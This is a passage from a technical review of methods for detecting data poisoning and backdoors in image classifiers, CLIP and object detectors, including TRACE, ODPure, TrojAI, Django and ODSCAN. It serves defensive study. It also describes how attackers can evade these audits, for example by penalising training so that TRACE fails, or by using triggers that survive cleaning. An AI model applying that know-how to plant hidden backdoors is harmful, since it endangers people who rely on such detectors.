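Lin and colleagues also prove that RPP will detect any trigger above a certain strength, provided that noise makes the model less confident in the attacker's class. Their upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.05 + 1/101, or about 6%, with 100 clean calibration images and a 5% error setting, but the rate often exceeded this in their own tests. This may be because the bound requires the calibration images to behave like the images under inspection. A model may respond more steadily to images it has trained on than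 to new ones, which would make clean training images look suspicious.

Some audits don't need classes. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Attackers can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning as little as 0.01% of its training data. At that rate, a poisoned picture in a random batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one, since 0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90. When it is, its nearest neighbors in feature space are clean pictures, which are unusually far away.

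This makes scarce poison easier to find, whereas spectral signatures fail when there is too little of it. With a ResNet-50 image model, the best distance measures had AUROCs of at least 0.97 against all ten attacks. They were less reliable with a vision transformer, where AUROC fell to about 0.71 for an attack that left the captions correct.

Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of the data with the most suspicious scores and retrained CLIP. For most attacks the ASR dropped below 1%, and clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because web data contains a lot of junk. They also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. A publicly released model had learned this association, and a pattern recovered from it changed the model's answer on 99% of test images.

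*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters such data without first training a model on it. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It also removed data from datasets that had no poison.

### When the trusted images are poisoned

Confusion training and SCR both depend on the trusted images being clean. If 1% of the suspect dataset is poisoned, 300 images picked from it at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), which the owner would then have to spot by looking through them.

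Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, warn that even slight contamination of the trusted data can ruin defenses that rely on it. They cite *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which tested five such defenses. Performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one defense perform worse than chance. When 48 professional annotators inspected images for poisoning, they missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were still correct.

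If one of the trusted deer in the earlier example is really a patched truck with features (1, 5), SCR can rebuild other patched trucks from it almost perfectly, and their residuals shrink to nearly zero. In confusion training, a triggered image among the trusted ones would get random labels like the rest, which would weaken the rule the method is meant to preserve. Neither effect has been measured, but both would make the audit miss poison.

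Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take the trusted photographs themselves. This should prevent an attacker from poisoning them, but the photographs also have to resemble the dataset. If they all show sunny streets, SCR may not be able to rebuild a clean image of a snowy one. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* instead proposes a method that looks for images a model predicts easily after learning from clean data. It can select about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough for most defenses.

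SAGE instead uses poisoned images that someone has already found. Its default setup for CIFAR-10 uses only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. SAGE compares every other image with these 22, giving more weight to the most similar, and removes the image if the poisoned examples carry at least half the total weight.

Against three attacks that aim to misclassify one particular image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. It did less well against four backdoor attacks whose poisoned images had correct labels, where the ASR after cleaning was still 13% to 46%. Confusion training left a lower ASR than SAGE for one of these backdoors, but 57% to 81% for the other three. SAGE could help an owner who already has a suspicious image find more like it, but it doesn't help find the first one.

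### Twenty poisoned images among 14,041

The main *TransCAB* experiments used a training set of 14,041 images, 20 of them poisoned. Suppose an audit catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of 2%, similar to SCR's on CIFAR-10. It would also flag about 280 of the 14,021 clean images, so only 20 of the about 300 flagged images, or one in 15, would be poisoned.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. At 0.1%, the rate confusion training achieved on ImageNet, the audit would flag 14 clean images, and more than half of the flagged images would be poisoned. At 20%, it would flag about 2,800 clean images, and only one flagged image in 141 would be poisoned.

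If the owner only wants a safe model, it may be reasonable to remove all 300 without sorting them. They make up 2.1% of the dataset, and classifiers can often tolerate losing much more. When Qi and colleagues used only 250 trusted images, confusion training wrongly discarded up to 21% of the clean images in CIFAR-10. The retrained classifiers were still over 91% accurate, compared with about 94% when no images were removed.

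But this works only if the false alarms are spread fairly evenly. COCO has hair dryers in only about 190 training images, so 280 false alarms concentrated there would remove the class from the dataset. Clean images that look unusual, such as a person in a wheelchair at night, may also be more likely to be flagged, and a self-driving car's detector has to be trained on such images. In these cases, someone should look at the flagged images before deleting them, which takes a few hours at most for 300 images.

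Confusion training flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 when it contained no poison. At that rate, it would flag about 310 images in a clean dataset of this size, so 300 flagged images are not evidence that a supplier tampered with the data. SCR's class check is more informative here because it flagged nothing in the three clean datasets.

### Applying these methods to boxes

The published tests of confusion training and SCR use samples with one label each. If an owner applied either method to cutouts of the annotated boxes in a detection dataset, false alarms would add up quickly. With a false positive rate of 2% per box, a clean street scene with 30 boxes would have a 45% chance of at least one flagged box (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45).

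The owner couldn't simply delete the flagged boxes, either, because the objects would still be in the pictures without annotations, like the people in a disappearance attack. It would be safer to remove the whole image, cover the object, or set the training code to ignore that area.

SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class. This assumption holds for the BadDet attacks that rename objects as "person", but not for an attack such as UBA, which affects objects of every class. If the shift is about 0.35 long in every class, the median is also about 0.35, and no class stands out. Yang and colleagues plan to extend the class check to several targets. Confusion training caught most of the poison when the trigger affected all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but those classes were equal in size.

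On the other hand, SCR might find the patched hair dryers that Cheng and colleagues added to COCO. That class has no clean images left, but SCR uses the trusted images for comparison. In one test where half of the attacked class was poisoned, SCR caught 99.96% of the poisoned images, while SPECTRE caught 37.5%. The owner would still have to find or photograph about 30 clean hair dryers.

Disappearance attacks are again the hardest case, since both methods need a label for every sample. An owner could use a separate detector to find people who have no box, crop them out, and label the crops "background". Confusion training might then flag the crops that the spoiled model still classifies as background because of the trigger. But this would be a new method, and the accuracy figures for classifiers are weak evidence of how well it would work.

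## TRACE: flagging images by how steady the detections are

Confusion training and SCR offer no direct way to find a person whose box the attacker has deleted. Another approach is to alter an image, run it through a trained detector and see how the detections change. A trigger is a much simpler cue than the ordinary look of a person or a car, so the detector should respond to it differently when the rest of the image changes.

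Researchers have built three such methods for object detectors: Detector Cleanse, TRACE and ODPure. They screen images that arrive while a detector is in use. An owner could in principle run them over a training set too, but that changes the problem in several ways.

### Detector Cleanse

Detector Cleanse comes from the 2022 BadDet paper, in which Chan and colleagues proposed it as a defense against their own attacks. It blends other objects into each predicted box and measures how undecided the detector becomes about the class. The measure is entropy. If the detector gives class *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

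*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03. The method has four steps:

1. Cut 100 object regions out of clean images, which can come from a different dataset.
2. Blend each region into each box that the detector predicts, which gives 100 versions of every box.
3. Average the entropy over the 100 versions.
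4. Flag the image if the average for any box lies outside the band *m* ± Δ. Here *m* is the mean entropy for clean boxes and Δ is about twice the standard deviation.

Chan and colleagues used *m* = 0.51. With Δ = 0.3, the band runs from 0.21 to 0.81. Blending bits of dogs and chairs into a clean car might produce probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, which give an entropy of 0.52, inside the band. If the detector has been trained to classify a patch as "person", it still does so after blending, and the entropy falls below the band. A disappearance trigger weakens the correct class without strengthening another, so the entropy is above the band. Catching a disappearance trigger this way presumably requires the detector to output at least a weak box for the hidden person, since otherwise there is nothing to blend.

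They tested the method on 500 clean and 500 poisoned VOC images, using Faster R-CNN. These are the results for Δ = 0.3, in percent:

| What the trigger does | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object appears | 4.1 | 4.9 | 91.0 |
| One object renamed | 6.2 | 5.2 | 88.6 |
| Object disappears | 7.7 | 5.0 | 87.3 |

When one patch changed every object's label, accuracy was 82.6%. For the three attacks in the table, narrowing the band to ±0.25 roughly doubled the false alarms, and widening it to ±0.35 halved them but let more poisoned images through.

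The three figures in each row add up to 100, which is odd because the paper defines the error rates separately for poisoned and clean images. With 500 of each, the accuracy in the first row should be 95.5%. If 91.0% is correct, the error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images, and Detector Cleanse missed 8.2% of the poisoned images and flagged 9.8% of the clean ones.

Either way, it did much better than STRIP, an older blending method that Chan and colleagues adapted from classifiers to detectors. At a 5% false alarm rate, STRIP missed at least 30% of the poisoned images.

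### Changing the background

TRACE combines two tests, one of which changes the background. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* presented TRACE at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

Detectors rely heavily on context. According to the paper's supplementary material, about 90% of the balls in COCO appear on sports fields, so a detector may be less sure of a ball in a kitchen. But a trigger appears in many kinds of scenes in the poisoned training data, so the detector learns to recognize it anywhere.

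TRACE therefore blends 30 background pictures faintly into the image, one at a time, and records the detector's confidence in each detected object. Confidence in a clean object tends to vary with the background, while confidence in a false "person" produced by a patch hardly changes. In one example with 50 backgrounds, the variance of the false person's confidence was only 0.008.

Detections of some ordinary objects are just as steady. Stop signs, for example, all have the same shape and color, so detectors recognize them almost regardless of context. To avoid flagging such objects, TRACE compares each detected object with a reference picture of its class from the internet and ignores those that look too similar to the picture. It uses the lowest variance among the remaining objects as the image's background score.

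### Moving a stop sign around

A disappearance trigger leaves no detection whose confidence TRACE could measure, so the second test looks for such triggers by adding a new object to the foreground. A stop sign worked best because detectors recognize it reliably.

TRACE pastes small stop signs at random positions in an image and runs the detector again, repeating this 50 times. On a clean image, the detector finds the signs with steady confidence wherever they are. Near a disappearance trigger, the confidence drops sharply, because the detector has learned to treat the area around the trigger as background. If a sign covers the trigger completely, the confidence for that sign recovers, and the detector may also find the hidden person again. TRACE adds up these changes and computes their variance over all the positions.

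The two tests thus point in opposite directions. A poisoned image is suspiciously steady when the background changes, or suspiciously unsteady when the stop sign moves. TRACE combines the variances into one score:

score = σ(stop-sign variance) − σ, where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. Suppose a clean image has a stop-sign variance of 0.02 and a background variance of 0.06. Its score is 0.505 − 0.515, or −0.010. If a patch produces a false person with a background variance of 0.008, the score rises to +0.003. If a disappearance trigger instead raises the stop-sign variance to 0.15, the score is +0.022. With a threshold of zero, TRACE flags every image whose stop-sign variance is larger than its background variance.

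The defender needs only the detector's output, some public background images and one reference image per class. The defender doesn't need the training data or access to the detector's weights.

### How well TRACE separates the images

TRACE's developers tested it on three detectors and three datasets against seven attacks: the four BadDet attacks, UBA, Detector Collapse and the disappearance version of the attack that changes only labels. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven attacks. TeCo is a method for classifiers. It makes 75 damaged copies of an image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur and noise) at five levels of severity, and checks how consistently the predictions respond.

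| Dataset and detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | TeCo | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.578 | 0.539 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.554 |
| COCO, DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.569 | 0.533 |
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.552 | 0.551 |
| VOC, DETR | 0.818 | 0.628 | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Traffic signs, YOLOv5 | 0.914 | 0.651 | 0.561 | 0.538 |

TRACE had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on COCO and VOC against BadDet's disappearance attack. This is an advance because most feature-based audits have no sample to examine when an object has no box. TRACE did worst against the label-only attack, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The trigger in that attack is a combination of ordinary objects, which behave partly like triggers and partly like ordinary objects.

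The TRACE paper makes two criticisms of Detector Cleanse. One is that it is inaccurate, which the table supports. However, TRACE's developers had to rebuild the method from its description because the original code isn't public, and their comparison leaves out Faster R-CNN on VOC, the combination Chan and colleagues tested.

It is harder to accept the other criticism, that Detector Cleanse assumes complete knowledge of the attack because it applies different criteria to different attacks. Chan and colleagues describe a single two-sided band, set the same way for all four attacks. Their defender expects a trigger to shift the entropy but doesn't have to know in which direction.

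### Attackers who know about TRACE

The TRACE paper also simulates an attacker who knows how the method works. Unlike someone who only supplies data, this attacker controls training and so can penalize the detector whenever the steadiness of its detections differs between triggered and clean images.

With a light penalty, the backdoors worked in 89% to 98% of cases and TRACE still had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. With the heaviest penalty, TRACE's AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, but the backdoors also worked less often, in 58% to 73% of cases. The developers conclude that attackers have to give up too much of the backdoor's effectiveness to evade TRACE.

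That seems optimistic. At the second-heaviest penalty, the disappearance backdoor still hid its target in 75% of cases, while TRACE's AUROC was 0.58, not much better than guessing. An attacker who wants a car to miss pedestrians might well accept a 75% success rate in exchange for being harder to detect.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

Detector Cleanse and TRACE flag an image, which then has to be thrown away or reviewed. *ODPure*, from September 2026, tries to recover the correct detections:

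1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as noise, blur, fog and compression) at three levels of severity.
2. Repair each copy with a generative image-restoration model, which restores ordinary objects well but often not the trigger.
3. Run the detector on all 45 repaired copies.
4. Group boxes of the same class that lie close together. Discard groups that are too small, with the minimum set at 10, and keep the most confident box from each of the others.

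Steadiness suggests poisoning only for certain kinds of image change. TRACE's assumption that triggers are steady is compatible with ODPure's assumption that they are erratic because the two methods change images differently. A faint new background leaves the patch almost intact, but blur can destroy its pattern. In one test, a single type of blur cut the ASR of a disappearance backdoor from 99.9% to 34.5%, while changing the contrast had almost no effect.

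The results on COCO, in percent, show mAP and ASR before and after cleaning:

| What the trigger does | Detector | mAP before | mAP after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects renamed | YOLOv5 | 0.4 | 52.0 | 94.6 | 1.5 |
| Objects renamed | Faster R-CNN | 6.3 | 47.0 | 91.9 | 16.3 |
| Object disappears | YOLOv5 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 99.9 | 25.4 |
| Object disappears | Faster R-CNN | 50.3 | 51.4 | 81.7 | 28.0 |
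| False object appears | YOLOv5 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| False object appears | Faster R-CNN | 49.1 | 49.5 | 95.4 | 0.0 |

Cleaning removes all the false objects, but about a quarter of the hidden people stay hidden. In the disappearance rows, mAP was nearly normal even before cleaning because, as in BadDet, losing one class barely changes an average over 80 classes.

These results are all for a chessboard patch. A plain white patch survives much better, because it has little fine detail for the damage to destroy. After cleaning, its ASR was still between 24% and 73% on COCO and VOC. The paper describes this as a reduction of more than 60%, but the largest relative reduction in its results is 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%.

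### Running the checks over the training set

Nobody seems to have tested any of these three methods on the training images of a poisoned detection dataset. *ODPure* mentions dataset sanitization as a possible use but reports no experiment on it.

Unlike the defender these methods assume, the owner of a dataset can compare the detector's output with the annotations and has full access to the detector, having trained it. *IBD-PSC* (2024), a method for image classifiers, uses such access to amplify some of the model's internal parameters and check whether its prediction stays the same. Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, it had an average AUROC of 0.978 on newly arriving images, compared with 0.754 for a method that changes only the pixels.

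But poisoned images will look ordinary if the detector hasn't learned the backdoor. TRACE's developers tested only backdoors with an ASR above 90%. The T-shirt backdoor of Ma and colleagues mostly failed on Faster R-CNN, so training a Faster R-CNN on their photographs would probably reveal little about the poisoning, even though the photographs would still be dangerous to a YOLO detector.

Memorization may also make clean images look suspicious. The detector sees every clean image many times during training, so it may come to recognize a particular ball in a particular kitchen with great confidence. Its detections could then stay steady when the background changes, which TRACE treats as a sign of poisoning. The owner could reduce this effect with a five-way split like ObjectLab's, so that no detector checks images it has trained on. Each detector would still see about 80% of the poison, which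 is usually enough to learn the backdoor. The split would require training five detectors, and it is also untested.

Even without memorization, TRACE would wrongly flag many clean images. Its average F1 score with YOLOv5 on COCO was 0.877. If half of the test images were poisoned and both kinds of error were equally common, TRACE caught about 88% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset like *TransCAB*'s, with 20 poisoned images among 14,041, it would flag about 18 poisoned images and 1,680 clean ones, so only about 1% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

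TRACE needs a manageable amount of computation, running the detector about 80 extra times per image. For the 118,000 COCO training images, that is 9.4 million runs, or a little over a day at 100 images per second. *ODPure* takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, mostly for the restoration, so the same dataset would take about 20 days on that card.

An owner could shorten this by cleaning only images that another check has flagged. If a person without a box appears in the output only after cleaning, that is far more suspicious than an ordinary omission, because it suggests something in the picture was hiding the person.

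### What happened with classifiers

Researchers have run such checks on poisoned training data for image classifiers. *SCALE-UP* (2023) introduced the best-known one, which multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at maximum brightness. Its score, scaled prediction consistency, is the share of these five copies that keep the original predicted class. If four do, the score is 0.8. Poisoned images should score high because the trigger still works after scaling.

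In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied three methods to the training images of poisoned classifiers: a version of this check, an adaptation of STRIP, and a method of their own. The table shows some of the AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 0.3% in the last row and 10% in the others.

| Attack | Scaled prediction consistency | STRIP | Pal and colleagues' method |
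|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.832 | 0.9996 | 0.951 |
| Faint overlay | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.953 |
| Patch, labels correct | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.954 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.905 |

The idea can work on training data, but not reliably. STRIP was almost perfect in the first three rows but failed in the last, where it ranked most clean images as more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

Pal and colleagues also looked at why the pixel check makes mistakes. Some clean images keep their class because the main object is dark and keeps its shape when the picture becomes much brighter. Some poisoned images change class because brightening turns both the trigger and its surroundings white. Their method avoids many of these mistakes by learning where the trigger is and testing only that part of the image. It needs no clean images or hand-picked threshold, but on CIFAR-10 it still wrongly flagged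 10% to 16% of the clean images.

Their retraining results show that a high detection rate may not be enough to remove a backdoor. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method caught 93.5% of the images with the faint overlay and flagged only 0.3% of the clean ones. The classifier they then trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 89%. The poisoned images it missed, about 0.65% of the original dataset, were enough to plant the backdoor again.

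## TrojAI and ODSCAN: searching a trained detector for a hidden trigger

Pal and colleagues' retraining result is a reason to check the finished model as well as the data, because a model trained on a cleaned dataset can still learn a backdoor. Checking the model can also expose poison that is invisible in the full-size images, such as the poison in *TransCAB*.

Because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, the usual method is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the detector to a pattern that makes it fail. Much of the evidence on how well this works for object detectors comes from TrojAI, a US government research program.

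### TrojAI's hidden test sets

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get their models from outsiders and never see the training data. Finding poisoned images in a dataset was outside the program's initial scope, although the teams explored it a little.

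NIST built the tests and produced 19,264 models over the program, about half of them with a backdoor. Each round had a public set of models for developing a method and a hidden set for testing it. Research teams submitted software, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access, so nobody could examine the hidden models by hand.

Two TrojAI rounds covered object detectors. For round 10, in 2022, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offered 144 public detectors trained on COCO, half of them poisoned. Round 13, in 2023, was harder. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists three detector designs (SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR) and two kinds of image (aerial photographs, and invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes). As in BadDet, the triggers could make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report false ones. A fourth effect, localization, moved an object's box up,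 down or sideways by the box's own size.

Some triggers worked only in the right color, shape, texture or position. NIST also put harmless triggers into the training data, including that of clean detectors, so a detector trained on images with odd patches wasn't necessarily poisoned.

In round 13, each entry had ten minutes per detector to estimate the probability that it was poisoned. The leaderboard reported the AUROC, calculated over detectors instead of images. It also reported the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability an entry gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The goal was a loss below 0.34, the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time.

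Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the program, because a badly trained model that keeps making the same mistake looks much like a poisoned one. NIST therefore tried to make all its models accurate. It left 1,119 detectors out of round 13 because they were either not accurate enough or surplus. An owner's detector, trained on a small or messy dataset, may be harder to judge than NIST's.

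### Working backwards to a trigger

Trigger inversion is easiest to follow for an image classifier:

1. Take a few clean images of one class, such as trucks, and choose a wrong answer, such as "deer".
2. Put the same small random pattern on every image.
3. Measure how far the classifier is from answering "deer" and adjust the pattern to bring it closer. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patterns.
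4. Do the same for other pairs of classes.
5. Compare the patterns. If one is unusually small or works unusually well, the model probably has a backdoor.

The search adjusts a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. An image *x* becomes (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the pattern has 20 there, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 200, a value of 1 changes it to 20, and a value of 0.5 gives 110. In the notation of Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Django* (2023), slightly simplified, the search minimizes

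average loss for the wrong answer + *β* × Σ *m*

where *β* determines how much the size of the pattern counts.

A large enough pattern can make almost any classifier call a truck a deer, since the pattern could be a picture of a deer. But suppose it takes a pattern of 400 to 600 pixels to make the classifier choose each of eight other wrong labels, and only 12 pixels to make it choose "deer". A resemblance between trucks and deer would be a poor explanation for that difference, so a planted shortcut is more likely.

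### Why detectors make the search harder

A classifier gives one answer per image, but SSD considers 8,732 candidate boxes before it discards the weak and duplicate ones. The simplest adaptation of trigger inversion tries to change every candidate box around an object, but a real trigger doesn't change them all. In one poisoned detector that Shen and colleagues examined, the trigger changed only about ten of the 84 candidate boxes around the object. Including the other boxes misdirected the search.

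The average loss can also be misleading for disappearance attacks. Suppose 71 of the 84 boxes are classified as background with a probability of 0.99, and the other 13 with a probability of 0.6. The average loss is about 0.09, which suggests the search has nearly succeeded. But those 13 boxes give the object a probability of up to 0.4, so the detector still reports it. Shen and colleagues observed this in a poisoned Faster R-CNN, where the loss fell below 0.1 but the pattern never hid the object.

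The auditor also has to guess which class the attacker targeted, what the trigger makes the detector report instead, and where the trigger goes. COCO's 80 classes alone give 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs of targeted and reported classes. Three older inversion methods, adapted from classifiers, took about 50 hours per detector on average.

Finally, an approximate trigger may not work, because many planted triggers require a specific shape or color. On some clean detectors, a search can also find a patch that causes the same error in more than half of the images, although nobody planted it.

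### How Django and ODSCAN narrow it

Django gives more weight to candidate boxes that overlap the object well and are close to switching to the wrong class. Boxes that are far from switching or have already switched count for little. The weights follow a bell curve whose center and width change as the search proceeds.

To avoid testing every pair of classes, Django first runs the detector on clean images. Poisoning often leaves a slight bias toward the attacker's class even without the trigger, so Django tests only the wrong classes that the detector predicts often. For COCO, this cut the number of pairs from 6,320 to about 93.

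Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.913 for Django on 168 detectors from the public sets of both rounds, compared with about 0.59 for the older methods. Most of these tests covered only misclassification and disappearance. Django was also slow, taking 229 to 2,129 seconds per detector depending on the design and the dataset. Only one of the six combinations finished within round 13's ten-minute limit, although the researchers used different hardware from NIST's.

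Much of the same team then built a faster method. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN* (2024), who are not the team behind Align, treat "background" as one more class. A disappearance is then a change from object to background, a false object is the reverse, and a box that moves is both at once. One search can therefore cover all four effects:

1. Put random patches on or near objects, see which wrong classes gain the most probability, and keep the five most promising pairs.
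2. Search for a pattern that changes all the relevant candidate boxes. After 20 rounds, weight each box by how strongly it already leans toward the wrong class, and continue for ten more.
3. Restrict the pattern to a simple polygon, such as a triangle or a rectangle, and adjust its outline along with its colors.
4. Call the detector poisoned if the final pattern works on at least 60% of the images and the detector's confidence in the wrong answer is at least 0.8.

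Cheng and colleagues removed each step in turn and tested the result on 12 poisoned and 12 clean detectors:

| Version | Poisoned detectors caught | Clean detectors flagged | Seconds per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 11 | 1 | 449 |
| No selection of pairs | 11 | 2 | 8,565 |
| No weighting of boxes | 9 | 1 | 510 |
| No polygon | 6 | 1 | 463 |
| No confidence check | 12 | 4 | 444 |

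Selecting pairs saves most of the time, and the polygon affects detection the most. With only 24 detectors in the test, a difference of one or two detectors could easily be due to chance.

### Results and failures in round 13

ODSCAN came first on round 13's hidden test set, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.763 for the second-best entry. It was also the only entry to meet the loss target, with a loss of 0.283 against 0.585 for the next best. Those losses correspond to giving the correct answer a probability of about 75% and 56%. ODSCAN took 430.8 seconds per detector. In the easier round 10, it came second, with an AUROC of 0.951 against 0.963 for the winner.

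These are the most reliable figures for this approach, because NIST chose the detectors and kept them hidden. On the public detectors, ODSCAN caught 95.4% of the poisoned detectors and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the clean ones, but Cheng and colleagues had used public detectors to set the thresholds. All the poisoned detectors had an ASR above 90%, so the results are little evidence of how well ODSCAN detects weaker backdoors.

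Cheng and colleagues describe several ODSCAN failures. In one detector, the trigger had to cover the whole traffic sign, and a partly overlapping patch worked only half the time. In another, none of the random patches in the first step resembled the trigger, so ODSCAN never tested the right pair. Using 500 random patches per class instead of 30 solved this but would take much longer. ODSCAN also missed a trigger spread over the whole image. The pattern it found worked only 10% of the time, but without the polygon restriction the search found one that worked every time.

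Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is much faster but works best when the model is small and there is a set of similar models to compare it with. They also find that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another.

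### Checks that don't search for a trigger

Two other methods look for side effects of a backdoor. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) compares the scores that the two stages of detectors such as Faster R-CNN give the same region. If a trigger affects only one stage, the two scores should differ. Zhang averages the differences, ignoring very small ones, and flags the detector if the average exceeds 0.58.

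Four clean detector designs averaged 0.46 to 0.55, clearly below the averages of 0.61 to 0.72 for their poisoned versions. However, the procedure needs images that already carry the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. It also can't check one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

DistScan, the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, needs no trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and calculates each class's share of the candidate boxes before the detector removes duplicates. It then compares these shares with those in the training annotations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

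Suppose the training objects are 60% cars, 30% people and 10% bicycles. If a detector's candidate boxes are 58% cars, 31% people and 11% bicycles, the divergence is about 0.0002. If training on poisoned data has made the detector more likely to propose boxes for people, and the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.023, roughly a hundred times larger.

In the August 2026 paper, DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors, 216 of them poisoned. The triggers made a detector relabel every object in the scene, miss every object or fill the image with false ones. On further attacks and detector designs, including the BadDet attacks on single objects, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for Zhang's method.

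The 96.99% is probably too optimistic, since the researchers chose the threshold for flagging a detector that worked best on the same detectors they tested. For Faster R-CNN, the result also depends heavily on how DistScan is set up. DistScan ignores candidate boxes with a confidence below 0.0005, and raising this cutoff to 0.001 lowered accuracy on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. On VOC, using whole photographs instead of cropped objects lowered accuracy by a similar amount. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to the cutoff.

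Dataset auditors face another difficulty that the paper doesn't discuss, because the class shares come from annotations the attacker may have changed. If the attacker has relabeled thousands of objects as "person", the share of that class rises both in the annotations and among the candidate boxes, so the divergence may be smaller than expected.

ODSCAN caught none of the 216 poisoned detectors in the main test. According to the paper, this is because ODSCAN looks for a trigger near one object that turns one particular class into another, and these triggers don't work that way. But Cheng and colleagues had tested ODSCAN on the attack that renames every object and caught 29 of 30 poisoned detectors. The two teams used different images and mostly different detectors. The later paper also suggests that ODSCAN can't reconstruct chessboard triggers. Neither paper establishes which difference explains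 the conflicting results, so a clean result from ODSCAN is weak evidence against a backdoor that affects the whole scene.

Zhang's method had an AUROC of 0.00 when the trigger produced false objects everywhere, which means every poisoned detector looked more consistent than every clean one. The measurement separated the two groups, but in the opposite direction, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which direction to expect.

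### From a recovered trigger to the poisoned images

A recovered trigger could give the owner of a dataset what most other audits lack, which is something specific to look for. ODSCAN also indicates which class changes into which, and this suggests what kind of annotation error to expect. The owner could then search the training set as follows:

1. Slide the recovered pattern over each image, at several sizes, and keep the places that match best. The images should be at training size, in case someone has used image-scaling camouflage.
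2. Check the annotations there. If the trigger turns people into background, look for people without a box near the matches.
3. Compare how often that error occurs near the matches and elsewhere.

If 40 of 50 people near a matching patch have no box, carelessness is a very unlikely explanation, even in a dataset with as many omissions as COCO.

This procedure is an inference from how the tools work, and neither the Django paper nor the ODSCAN paper tests it. Cheng and colleagues instead used recovered triggers to repair detectors. They put each trigger on clean images with correct annotations and trained the detector further on them, which reduced the ASR to almost zero for three kinds of attack on SSD and Faster R-CNN. This helps someone who has only the model, but it leaves the poisoned images in the dataset, where they could affect the next detector trained on it. Reese and colleagues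 warn that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

The search would fail if the recovered pattern didn't look like the real trigger. For one detector whose trigger was a gray triangle, an older inversion method recovered a visibly different pattern, while ODSCAN recovered one very close to the triangle. When the match is poor, the owner could compare features instead of pixels by putting the recovered pattern on clean objects, recording the detector's features for them, and looking for training images with similar features. This method is also untested here.

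### Ordinary objects as triggers

Trigger inversion can sometimes find a trigger that is an ordinary object. Cheng and colleagues trained 40 detectors with clean-image backdoors, in which a combination of two objects acts as the trigger. ODSCAN caught 39 of them by finding a patch that resembled one of the objects. However, the scenes were artificial and contained small, flat traffic signs, which suit a search for small polygons.

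A trigger printed on a T-shirt would probably be harder to find. It folds, turns and changes size, and on a person near the camera it can be far wider than ODSCAN's default search area, which is 6% of the image width. Enlarging the search area can make detection worse. When Cheng and colleagues widened it to 25%, ODSCAN caught only 3 of 12 poisoned detectors instead of 11, although the triggers in that test were small. The search might still succeed if a small part of the shirt's print were enough to activate the backdoor.

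### A verdict on one model

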